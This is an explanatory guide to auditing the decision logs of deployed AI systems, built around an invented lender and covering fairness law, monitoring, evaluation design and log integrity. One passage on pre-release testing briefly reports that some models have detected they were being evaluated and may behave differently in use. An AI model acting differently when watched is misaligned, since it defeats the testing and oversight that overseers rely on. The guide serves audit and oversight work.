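# Reviewing the decision logs of deployed AI systems for intended and unintended consequences

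## What a review of decision logs is and what it looks for

An outcome review examines the decisions that an AI system has made or advised on while in use, and what followed from them. The reviewer works mainly from the decision log, which records each decision with its inputs, output, time and system version. Lenders use such systems to choose who gets a loan, employers use them to choose whom to interview, and parts of the US criminal justice system use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Language-model agents, a newer kind of system, carry out tasks on their own, and their logs record the actions they take.

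An AI system's provider is the organisation that builds it, and its deployer is the one that uses it to make decisions. They are often different companies. The deployer usually holds the log, while the provider knows how the model works, so a reviewer may need information from both.

### From a score to a decision

Most systems that judge people use a model to turn facts about a case into a score, such as the estimated probability that a loan applicant will repay. The system recommends approval if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the deployer, and refusal if it doesn't. The threshold is a business choice, since a lower one means more loans but also more bad loans. In some organisations the recommendation is the decision. In others, a member of staff signs off each case and may depart from the recommendation, which is called an override.

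An invented lender will serve as the worked example. In one year it logs 14,000 applications, 10,000 from people in group A and 4,000 from people in group B. (The letters could stand for two ethnic groups, or for men and women.) It offers small loans and business loans. A model recommends approval or refusal, and a loan officer takes the final decision and may override the model. One entry in its log might look like this:

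| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application number | 01873 |
| Time of decision | February 12, 10:32 |
| System version | 1 |
| Product | Small loan |
| Inputs | $3,000 requested; income $2,900 a month; debt payments $640 a month; 7 months in current job |
| Score | 0.81 (estimated probability of repayment) |
| Threshold | 0.85 |
| Recommendation | Refuse |
| Loan officer's decision | Refuse |
| Override | No |

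This entry looks normal, since the score fell short and the officer agreed. It doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid, or whether people like this applicant fare worse than others with the same prospects. Checking for that kind of disparity requires comparing thousands of entries, which is one reason some laws require deployers to keep them.

### The three questions

A review answers three questions. Did the system do what it was meant to do? What else did it do? And to whom?

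A reviewer asks whether the system achieved its aims, what other effects it had, and who was affected. For a lender, the first question might depend on whether decisions got faster and fewer loans went unpaid. It is the easiest of the three to answer if somebody wrote the aims down. The second has no natural end, since nobody can list every effect a system might have. The third applies to both intended and unintended effects. For example, average repayment can improve while one group of applicants receives most of the wrong refusals.

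A reviewer sorts the effects they find into designed outcomes and side effects. A designed outcome is an effect that the people responsible for the system chose to bring about, as their own records show. A side effect is one that the system was not meant to produce, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

An effect can be foreseen and still be a side effect rather than a designed outcome. Suppose a bank's model gives heavy weight to the length of a person's credit history. An analyst warns in a memo that the model will turn away many recent immigrants, and the managers go ahead because they want fewer defaults. The extra refusals are a harmful side effect that the managers foresaw. If the managers had picked the rule to keep immigrants out, the same refusals would be a designed outcome. The log would be the same in both cases, so a reviewer could tell them apart only from the memo. Managers still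 bear some responsibility for a harm they knew about and accepted, even if it was a side effect.

Side effects can also be good. A system that answers at midnight may bring in shift workers who can't get to a branch during opening hours, a benefit the bank may not have foreseen. A reviewer who looks only for harm will miss it, and the bank may then remove it by accident in the next redesign.

### Protected groups, treatment and impact

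A protected group is a group of people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. The traits vary by statute. US law has two theories of how discrimination can happen, and both are also useful to reviewers outside the United States.

Disparate treatment occurs when a decision-maker intentionally uses a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others without good justification, whatever anyone intended. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of a stockroom employer who hires only people at least six feet tall. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it excludes far more women than men. The Supreme Court first accepted the theory of disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power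 Co.*, a case about job criteria that excluded Black applicants and had no significant relation to job performance.

A gap between groups is not enough to decide such a case. The claimant has to identify the rule that causes the gap and show that the gap is substantial. The employer may then justify the rule, for example by showing that staff must reach the top shelves. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would work, such as the step stools the Congressional Research Service suggests. A log review can show the size of the gap and sometimes its cause, but the rest of the argument depends on what the business needs and what else it could have done.

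The usual worry with a statistical model is the neutral-looking rule. Deleting race and sex from the inputs is easy but achieves little, because any rich dataset is likely to contain other variables that closely track them (Kim 2017, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*).

The legal standing of disparate impact in the United States has changed a good deal in the past two years. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority but did not restrict private lawsuits. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule on Regulation B, which implements the main federal law against discrimination in lending. According to the CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removes the "effects test" and states that the lending law does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The regulation covers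 consumer and business credit, so it would apply to both of the invented lender's products if the lender were American. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a notice to Congress from the Government Accountability Office, lists the rule's effective date as July 21.

Opinion on the rule is split. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which welcomes the change as a return to the text of the statute, reports that the proposal drew more than 64,000 comments. On October 29 two organisations, one of them the National Urban League, sued to stop the rule. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, sets out their case. In employment, the Justice Department issued a memorandum in June 2026 calling the federal disparate-impact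 guidelines unconstitutional. The lawyer Djuric notes in *US federal* (2026) that the memorandum is not binding and cannot shield an employer from liability.

Whether a gap breaks the law depends on the kind of decision, the place and the date, but the gap is calculated the same way in every case. A lender may well want to know whom it is turning away even where no regulator asks.

### Three other ways to check a system

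Testing before release is the most familiar way to check an AI system. The provider runs the system on past cases or standard test sets and counts the errors. This is cheap and catches mistakes before they affect anyone. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as AI 800-4 by the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the limits of such testing in its opening pages. Providers test mostly in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. Many AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input, so a test run shows only some of the possible behaviour. And some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

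How much each of these reasons matters depends on the system. A conventional credit-scoring model returns the same score for the same inputs and cannot detect that it is being tested. Problems are more likely to come from changes in who applies, or from how loan officers use the recommendations, which a test set does not capture. For an agent built on a language model, all of these reasons apply fully. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that a test known in advance encourages gaming. It cites Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road.

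A second check is to inspect the code or the model. Kim's essay replies to computer scientists and lawyers who had argued for building technical guarantees of fairness into systems from the start. Both sides accept that reading source code often fails to show what a program will do, and that nobody can test every possible input. Kim also argues that the causes of bias often lie outside the code. For example, if a hiring model learns to predict supervisors' ratings and the supervisors rate women unfairly, the model will too, even if its code has no errors. Bias can also arise when an employer measures physical strength for work that mostly requires nimble hands. Kim concludes that only actual outcomes can reveal whether a system has discriminatory effects.

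A provider with good data on future applicants could estimate many effects by simulation. But few providers have such data, and someone would still have to check the forecasts against the log later.

Inspection has one clear advantage in that it can show why a system treated people differently. Kim's opponents objected that inputs and outputs reveal very little about this, and Kim concedes the point. A log might show that the lender refuses group B more often, but to find out which variable is responsible, the reviewer has to look at the model or rerun cases with something changed.

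The third check is to submit made-up applications. Researchers invent pairs of applicants who are identical except for one trait, often signalled by a name, and compare the system's decisions. Social scientists have long used this method to test employers and landlords. It doesn't require the deployer's cooperation, so it suits outside researchers, who can usually see only a system's inputs and outputs. Because only the trait differs within each pair, researchers can attribute a consistent difference in decisions to it, though a name may suggest social class as well as race.

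Paired applications are good at detecting disparate treatment but can miss disparate impact entirely. If a man and a woman who are both six foot one apply to the stockroom employer, both get an interview. The experiment finds no difference because the applicants are matched on height, but the height rule still excludes most of the women who really apply. A log of real applicants includes those women, so a reviewer can use it to detect the disparate impact.

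### What NIST found about monitoring

NIST calls measurement after release "monitoring", which Rao and colleagues define broadly enough to include an outcome review. They give it three purposes: to confirm that a system works as expected in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to find unexpected consequences of deploying the system in a new or changing setting. The first purpose matches the first question of a review, and the other two together come close to the second question.

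They also divide monitoring into six categories. The first two columns of the table below give their categories and questions, and the third applies each to the invented lender.

| Category | Question | For the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do borrowers repay about as often as their scores predict? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Did an outage leave applications without a score? |
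| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Do loan officers understand the score, and when do they override it? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Have brokers worked out which answers to falsify? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does the lender follow the rules on credit decisions? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do the refusals change who can start a business in a town? |

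An outcome review draws mostly on functionality, human factors and large-scale impacts. The question of who is affected has no category of its own. Vadlamani and colleagues, who adopt the six categories for audits, put discriminatory outcomes under large-scale impacts, and legal requirements of fairness under compliance. If an organisation gave each category to a different team, it could easily end up with nobody comparing outcomes between groups.

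For anyone planning a review, the most important finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. Rao and colleagues base this on three workshops in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers. Reviewers sorted workshop remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme. The study collected what practitioners and researchers think is missing, but did not test any methods. Participants complained that it is often unclear what to monitor and how. One asked how monitoring differs from an audit, which the paper lists as an open question. It also lists the problem that the correct answers needed to check a system often arrive late, are expensive to get or never arrive. For example, a lender may have to wait years to find out that a loan has gone bad.

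NIST focused on generative AI but considers the concepts relevant to other kinds of AI. The shortage of methods is probably less severe for systems that score or select people. Since the 1970s, US employment guidance has called for comparing selection rates between groups, using what is now called the impact ratio. Reviewers of loan decisions can adapt this method, but reviewers of agents have far fewer established methods to draw on.

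Reports of individual incidents, which many organisations rely on, do not fill the gap. Rao and colleagues cite earlier researchers who questioned whether incident reports can capture a harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any single case. In an example from Kim, an employer receives thousands of call-centre applications a month and lets an algorithm pick the top tenth. The employer notices only after several months that the algorithm screens out applicants from racial minorities at a higher rate. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and has nothing to compare it with.

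Even with a complete log, two competent reviewers can disagree. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, the tool had flagged Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because common definitions of fairness generally cannot all be met when one group reoffends more often than the other. Vadlamani and colleagues treat the episode as a failure to specify in advance what requirements the tool had to meet.

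## Writing down what the system was meant to do before opening the log

A lender that reviews its own log can end up in a dispute like the one over COMPAS if nobody wrote down beforehand what the system was for. Suppose the lender approved fewer business loans after it started using the model. A manager can say that caution was the goal if unpaid loans also fell, but that nobody foresaw the harm if a local newspaper reports that a bakery closed because it couldn't get credit. The manager may be sincere both times. People who know how something turned out can easily believe that they intended it or that no one could have foreseen it, and the log contains nothing to prove them wrong.

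A reviewer writes down the system's aims before looking at any results. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (2026), a study of motion-capture software, describes AI auditing as a comparison of how systems behave with how they should behave. In an outcome review, most of the standard for how a system should behave comes from what the responsible people wrote at the time.

### Where to find the aims

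The evidence usually sits in several documents, each of them good for some purposes and poor for others.

| Document | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | The goal a public body has authority to pursue | How the system should pursue it |
| Business case | The benefits managers expected when they approved the spending | Most harms, and whether anyone believed the figures |
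| Contract | What the provider agreed to deliver | What the deployer planned to do with it |
| Training target | What the model learned to predict | Why the developers chose it |
| Threshold memo | Which kind of error the deployer preferred to make | Who would bear those errors |
| Impact assessment | Which harms somebody foresaw, and when | Whether anyone in charge read it |
| Change requests | The reason for each later alteration | Effects that had nothing to do with that reason |

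A public body's mandate may take the form of Cabinet decisions, ministerial directions, budget papers or local government decisions, according to *Auditing government policy* (2026), a fact sheet from the Queensland Audit Office in Australia. The invented lender has no mandate, so its reviewer starts with the business case, remembering that managers write business cases to get funding.

The threshold memo often reveals more about what the lender expected. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 0.85, so it turns away people whom its own model gives an 84% chance of repaying. If the lender only wants to make money on each loan, that threshold is right when one bad loan loses as much as about 5.7 good loans earn (0.85 divided by 0.15). A memo that sets out this reasoning shows that the lender expected to refuse many people who would have repaid, so it can't later describe those refusals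 as a surprise.

A missing memo proves much less, because staff who worry about lawsuits may avoid writing things down, and documents get lost. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) explains that some researchers use "reviewability" for an arrangement in which an organisation keeps technical and organisational documentation as well as its logs. If the lender has kept only the log, the reviewer can interview the people involved, but should mark their answers as recollections and date them.

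### When the model predicts something other than the purpose

A system's training target can differ from its stated purpose without anyone lying. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports an audit of a national child-welfare model in South America's Southern Cone. The model scores children so that the authorities can find those whose rights are at risk. Its developers needed a measurable proxy for a rights violation and chose entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family. The auditors tested five candidate variables and found that the developers had chosen this one because the model could predict it best, although it wasn't the closest to the harm the system was supposed to prevent.

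A high score in that system therefore means that children like this one tend to be separated from their families, an outcome that presumably depends partly on how officials have behaved in the past. A reviewer who checked the log only against the training target might find the predictions accurate and stop there. The auditors recommended telling every user about the difference.

People involved with the same system can want different things from it. The child-welfare model had an international funder, a ministry, developers and caseworkers. The lender's provider wants a model that predicts well for all the banks that buy it, and may have trained it on missed payments in the first year because that is what its data recorded. The lender wants quick decisions and fewer bad loans. A loan officer with a monthly sales target wants approvals, and one who was blamed for a bad loan last year probably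 wants the opposite. The reviewer should record who held each aim and leave the conflicts in, because an override that looks like a failure to the lender may be what the officer intended.

### The list of expected effects

The list of expected effects restates all this as claims that evidence in the log could disprove. Each row covers one effect and records who is affected, in which direction, by how much, and which measure would show it. The last column classifies the effect as intended, foreseen and accepted, or to be prevented. The lender's list has five rows.

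| Who is affected | Effect and direction | Expected size | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants for small loans | Shorter wait for a decision | From three days to one | Median time from application to decision | Aimed at |
| The lender | Fewer unpaid loans | Down by a tenth | Share of loans three months behind within a year | Aimed at |
| The lender | Less fraud, the reason for adding length of relationship with the bank to the model | Losses down by a quarter | Money lost to confirmed fraud per 1,000 loans, before and after the change | Aimed at |
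| Applicants new to their jobs | More refusals, including of people who would have repaid | Not estimated | Approval rate of applicants with under a year in their job, before and after the model | Foreseen and accepted |
| Borrowers | Loans they can't afford | None | Loans that push total debt payments above 40% of income | To be prevented |

A reviewer can't calculate the wait in the first row from the log entry shown earlier, because the entry has the time of the decision but not the time of the application. The reviewer can see this from the log's field names and ask for the missing application times before looking at any results.

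The size of each expected effect matters because almost any outcome could be described as "faster decisions", whereas a reviewer can check whether decision time fell from three days to one. If nobody estimated the size, as in the fourth row, the reviewer should say so and not add an estimate afterwards. The measure also has to match how people use the system. In the child-welfare audit, the auditors objected to reporting accuracy with a ROC curve, a standard summary across all possible thresholds, because it gave caseworkers no information about the threshold that triggers an alert. They recommended the detection rate, which would show caseworkers how much the model misses.

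The third row comes from a change request. Somebody who opens an account and applies for a loan the same week is a plausible fraud risk, so the new input makes sense. But no row covers how it affects applicants in group B. If the log later shows an effect on them, the list will be evidence that the lender had not recorded it as an aim or an accepted downside, but not that nobody had thought of it.

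A list like this is worth little if people can edit it after seeing the results. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that AI agents leave, guarded against this by freezing its design before the first run and signing and dating each later addition before the run it concerned. It lists all sixteen predictions that failed and names the few measures that were fixed only after reading a result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) also published a hash of its table of claims, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters it. The lender could send such a code to an outside lawyer on the day it finishes the list.

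These precautions help a lender less than they help a laboratory, because the lender's managers have watched approval figures all year, while the researchers fixed their plans before the experiments took place. Reviewers should therefore give more weight to documents from before the launch than to anything managers write for the review.

### Merton on why plans miss things

Even an honest list will have gaps, for reasons the sociologist Robert Merton gave in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He used "purposive action" to mean action that someone chooses with an aim in mind.

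Merton's first reason why actions have unanticipated consequences is ignorance. Some of it is unavoidable because too many circumstances interact, and some remains because finding out takes time and energy that people need for other things. The second is error, especially the habit of assuming that what worked last time will work again. The third is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the immediate result so much that they don't consider any others. The fourth is that people sometimes act because their values require it, without asking what will follow. In an example Merton took from Max Weber, Protestants worked hard and spent little out of religious duty and grew rich, and their wealth then wore away the austerity that had produced it. The fifth is that a public prediction can change what people do. Marx predicted growing misery for workers, which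 helped persuade them to organise, and this slowed the trend he had described.

The lender's fraud change looks most like the third case, because fraud was costing money and the team wanted it to stop. More data helps when the problem is ignorance, but it does little for a team with no reason to look.

Merton also saw how easily intentions shift afterwards, and recalled the rider who falls off a horse and announces that he was simply dismounting.

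### Evaluating without knowing the goals

The list carries a risk, because a reviewer who has just written down five effects will tend to look for those five. As a remedy, the evaluation theorist Michael Scriven proposed in 1972 that evaluators not be told the goals at all. *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation* (Youker, 2024) traces the idea to product testing. Testers at Consumers Union, which published *Consumer Reports*, set their own standards and tested products against them without asking manufacturers what they were trying to achieve. An evaluator who doesn't know a programme's goals can't sort its effects into results and side effects, and so has no reason to look harder at one kind than the other.

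Youker divides the method into four steps. The evaluators choose effects to examine without reference to the goals, find out what happened, decide whether the programme could have caused it, and judge whether it was good, bad or neutral. Scriven's version compared the effects with the needs of the people concerned. Youker considers that step unnecessary, though without it the evaluators need some other standard for calling an effect good.

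Youker reports that most evaluators regard goal-free evaluation as rhetoric, or as a reminder to set better goals. Critics have also complained that nobody explained how to do it. Blinding evaluators to the goal hardly works with a decision log whose score is labelled "estimated probability of repayment". A review also has to establish whether the system did what it was meant to do, which is impossible without knowing the goal. In a milder version, which Youker calls "goal-dismissive", evaluators don't need to be blinded because they may learn the goals but give them no special weight. Sometimes the goals aren't available. In 2005 anonymous donors in Kalamazoo, Michigan, made college free for graduates of the city's public schools and refused to state their goals publicly, so every evaluation of the gift is goal-free by default. A reviewer is in much the same position when the client has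 lost the documents that state what the system was meant to do.

One compromise is to use two teams and tell only one of them the goals. Youker, Zielinski and colleagues (2016), in *Who Needs Goals?*, tried this on a one-day course that taught summer-camp staff skills such as feeding and dressing campers. They randomly assigned 13 graduate students to the two teams, and the students' instructor acted as go-between, screening out anything that would reveal the goals to the goal-free team. The 30 trainers who had run the course then read both reports and rated them on 25 scales from −3 to +3. The average ratings were almost identical, at 1.91 for the goal-based report and 2.00 for the goal-free one. In a later discussion with 26 of the trainers, 14 preferred the goal-based report and nine the goal-free one. Several noticed that the teams had reached similar conclusions. One trainer liked the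 goal-free team's attention to something unplanned that happened during the course, while another thought the team had dwelt on minor details.

Evers (1980), in *A Field Study of Goal-Based and Goal-Free Evaluation Techniques*, also found no significant difference in how project directors rated the two kinds of report. Neither result settles much for a log review, because both studies measured how readers rated the reports rather than which team found more real side effects. The case for two teams therefore rests mainly on the reasoning behind it. A lender that can't afford two teams could have one person write the list and another go through the log and note anything odd before reading the list.

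### Whether a review may question the goal

A goal-based team measures success against the goal and a goal-free team ignores it, but neither asks whether anyone should have pursued it. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. One of their examples is a US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs when the aim was to find those who needed extra care. Such audits can lead to what they call "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, passes its compliance checks and is presented to the public with the authority of an audit. Nobody has to intend this, and it can happen even when the auditors do careful work. "Audit washing", described in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026),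 instead involves a poor audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who selected the objective, which alternatives those people considered, and what would happen without automation.

The main reply is that auditors have no mandate to judge policy. Under the UK's *National Audit Act 1983*, the national auditor may examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a public body uses its resources, but may not question the merits of its policy objectives. Queensland has a similar rule, which the Queensland Audit Office says is meant to keep the auditor out of political debate, because taking part would damage the office's reputation for independence. The office's fact sheet gives the example of an imaginary government that wants to cut serious crime by 10% in five years and sells country police stations to help pay for it. The auditor would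 not comment on whether cutting crime is the right aim or on the decision to sell, but might comment on whether 10% is realistic, whether another method would have been cheaper, and how the policy affected courts and prisons.

In Queensland, auditors may still report unintended harm, as well as objectives that are too vague to measure or are based on inaccurate information. The restriction also doesn't cover the internal policies and procedures of government agencies. A training target or a threshold looks more like a means than an objective, so an auditor could probably report that predicting cost is a poor way to find patients in need. Despite the British rule, the National Audit Office has worked on how to audit algorithms. Its *how to audit artificial intelligence models* describes guidance that the office produced with audit bodies in Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany.

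The health-care case therefore supports Ragnedda and Ruiu less than it first appears to. Their harder case is a punitive welfare policy carried out by a statistically balanced system. An auditor of that system could report who suffers and how much, but couldn't tell the government to abandon the policy. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also give affected communities a say in a system's objectives before deployment, so at least part of the challenge to those objectives would come from people who, unlike auditors, don't have to stay out of politics.

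These statutes don't apply to the invented lender. The terms of the job determine what its reviewer may question, and a lender paying for the review may not want its goals examined. The reviewer can still put each goal at the top of the list, with the name of the person who chose it and the alternatives they rejected.

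## What the log must contain and how to check it

To check each row of the lender's list of expected effects, the reviewer needs certain fields in the log. The log lacks the time of application, and the reviewer should look for other gaps before calculating anything. Engineers often set up logs to find software faults, which requires different information than this review does. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of AI agents, gives the example of a record that shows an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the agent to write to that recipient.

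### The fields a review needs

| Field | What a reviewer can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Every case considered, including early rejections | Calculate a true approval rate |
| Inputs as the system saw them | Replay the decision |
| Version of the model and threshold | Tell a change in the system from a change in who applies |
| Score | See how close refused applicants came to the threshold |
| Recommendation | Separate the model's effect from the loan officers' |
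| Override and its reason | Find out whether officers correct mistakes or add new ones |
| Final decision | Establish what happened to the applicant |
| Later outcome | Check whether the predictions came true |
| Appeal and its result | Find errors that applicants noticed themselves |
| Person identifier | Tell ten people refused once from one person refused ten times |

The entry for application 01873 has no outcome, appeal or person identifier. It also doesn't show which loan officer decided, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether overrides came from the whole staff or from two people. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports a similar gap at a company that had set up logging for its language-model product. The log identified the organisation using the product but not the person overseeing it. To fix this, the company would have had to change how users log in, which might have reduced their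 privacy.

Early rejections are the easiest cases to leave out of a log. If a lender's website turns away anyone who enters an income below a certain amount, the model never scores those people and the log may not record them. The approval rate then covers only those who got past the website, which could hide much of the difference between two groups. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports that Barcelona's public employment agency has this problem because it has no record of the candidates its search software leaves out.

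A person identifier lets a reviewer follow one person across several decisions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a company whose models score applicants on how they play online games. Each applicant had a unique ID, so the researchers could see that about 3.4 million people had submitted those applications and more than 500,000 had applied more than once.

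The log should store inputs as they were at the moment of decision. When the model assessed application 01873 in February, the applicant had been in the same job for seven months. If the log only points to a customer database that updates itself, a reviewer who opens the entry in December will see 17 months and may wonder why the model marked the applicant down. Some inputs, such as a long credit report, are too big or too sensitive to copy into every entry. For these, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests keeping a restricted copy elsewhere, a reference that matches only that version of the file, or the exact query with a list of the items it returned.

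The same work warns that a blank field can mean that nothing happened, that the software failed to record an event, or that an older version of the log stored it differently. An empty appeal field is therefore weak evidence that nobody appealed. The lender can fix this by writing "none" when there was no appeal and by giving the log format its own version number.

These fields are rarely stored together. The model's server has the score, the loan officers' software has the decision, and the accounts department's system has the repayments. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) calls this the "Fragmented Trace Problem" and proposes a single record for each decision, containing the inputs, logic, confidence, authorisation, time and any human override. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the purpose of such a record as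 letting someone reconstruct the decision. A lender that can't rebuild its software could get much of the benefit by using the same application number in all three systems.

Some organisations save space by logging only a sample of decisions. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool that looks for gaps in compliance with the EU AI Act, flags this as a fault. For the lender, logging one decision in a hundred would leave about 40 applicants from group B, too few for most comparisons.

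### Reconciling the count

The reviewer first checks the number of cases in the log against a count from another source. An outside company runs the invented lender's website and recorded 14,420 submitted forms for the year, while the log has 14,000 applications. The reviewer compares the two lists by application number, because comparing only the totals could miss entries that had disappeared if an equal number were duplicated.

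| | Applications |
|---|---|
| Forms the website received | 14,420 |
| Applicant sent the same form twice | −250 |
| Applicant withdrew before the model gave a score | −90 |
| Applications the log should contain | 14,080 |
| Applications the log does contain | 14,000 |
| Missing | 80 |

The missing applications are 0.6% of the total. The reviewer can check how much they could matter by calculating the extreme cases. Suppose half of the 4,000 logged applicants in group B got a loan. If all 80 missing applicants belonged to group B and the lender refused every one, the true rate would be 2,000 out of 4,080, or 49%. If the lender approved them all, the rate would be 51%. The missing applications could therefore account for a gap of one percentage point between the groups, but not a gap of ten.

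A credit bureau's invoices would also give the reviewer a count, but would exclude anyone the lender turned away before ordering a credit report. Payments from the lender's bank account can confirm approvals, although some approved applicants never take the loan.

Real logs can fail this check badly. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large online platforms must send a record of each content-moderation decision to a public database and also publish reports with totals. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two for eight platforms in the second half of 2025, when those platforms sent the database 630 million records. The comparison covered decisions the platforms made on their own initiative under their terms of service. YouTube reported 30 million of these, excluding advertisements, but the database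 had only 170,000. Facebook's figures were much closer, with 172 million in its report and 184 million in the database.

For YouTube's advertisements, the two counts differed by less than 2%, but the share of decisions that involved automation differed widely. A matching total therefore doesn't guarantee that the fields are right. The platforms also supplied both sets of figures, so even perfect agreement would be weaker evidence than an outsider's count.

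### Checking the entries

Next, the reviewer counts the entries for each day and looks for gaps. All 80 of the lender's missing applications are from two days in June when the log's server was down. That makes deliberate deletion less likely, though the reviewer should still ask for the engineers' report on the outage.

Trujillo and colleagues found much longer gaps in the moderation database. X sent no records on 52 days of the half-year, and TikTok sent none on 36. Pinterest sent nothing for 16 days in October but caught up the following week, so its records were late rather than lost. To tell late records from lost ones, a reviewer needs the time of each decision and the time the software wrote the entry.

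The third check is to replay a random sample of entries through the logged version of the model, using the logged inputs, and count the mismatches. If the score differs, someone may have changed the inputs since they were logged, or the version number may be wrong. If the score is the same but the recommendation differs, the threshold is the likely cause. If 300 entries all replay correctly, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all entries would fail, because a failure rate of 1% would produce 300 clean replays only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A clean replay doesn't show that the inputs were true, since an applicant may have lied about their income.

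Replay works well for conventional scoring models. The pymetrics models always return the same score for the same inputs, which let Bommasani and colleagues calculate how applicants would have scored for jobs they never applied for. A generative system's output can vary from run to run, so one mismatch proves little. A reviewer would have to run each case many times and check whether the logged output falls within the usual range.

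The reviewer then compares how often each field is blank in each group. If the lender sells its worst loans to a debt collector and stops recording what happens to them, the repayment field will be blank mostly for people who didn't repay. The group with more of those people will then seem to repay more often than it does, and dropping incomplete entries would build that error into every later result.

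The last check is whether anyone could have altered the log without leaving a trace. One safeguard extends the hash that the lender used to protect its list of expected effects. The software computes a code for each new entry from that entry and the previous code, so if someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, so the lender should regularly send the latest one to an outsider. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* describes a similar arrangement for agents, in which each action gets a signed receipt and the agent can't access the signing key. A chain of codes can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the log has no chain, the reviewer can compare it with old backups and ask who had permission to edit it.

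### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act sets logging duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used for hiring and for judging whether individuals are creditworthy. If the lender operated in the EU, these rules would cover its small loans to individuals but might not cover its business loans, at least when the borrower is a company.

Article 12 (full text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page) requires that high-risk systems technically allow for the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must be able to capture events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end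 of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. There are no required fields in the law for a credit model. Technical standards should eventually fill in the details, but both relevant standards were still drafts in spring 2026, according to Help Net Security.

Article 19 (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law. The lender would probably follow that rule.

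None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) confirms that the postponement covers Articles 12, 19 and 26. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such changes. A private lender that makes no significant design changes to its 2026 model might therefore never come under the logging rules.

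### Recording how people used the recommendation

Even a log with every field in the table records little about how the loan officer and the model worked together. For application 01873, it shows only that the officer agreed with the refusal. The officer may have phoned the applicant and checked a payslip, or may have clicked "agree" after three seconds with 40 files waiting.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of system events such as inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures, on this view, come from confusion about who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody really exercised. The paper proposes recording:

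- when authority passes between the person and the system
- the system's official role and the role it actually plays
- the points at which someone should check the work
- corrections of misunderstandings
- signs of "grounding", which in studies of conversation means that both sides share an understanding
- who owned the final decision

The lender's model officially only advises. If officers follow it in 99% of cases, its actual role may be closer to deciding.

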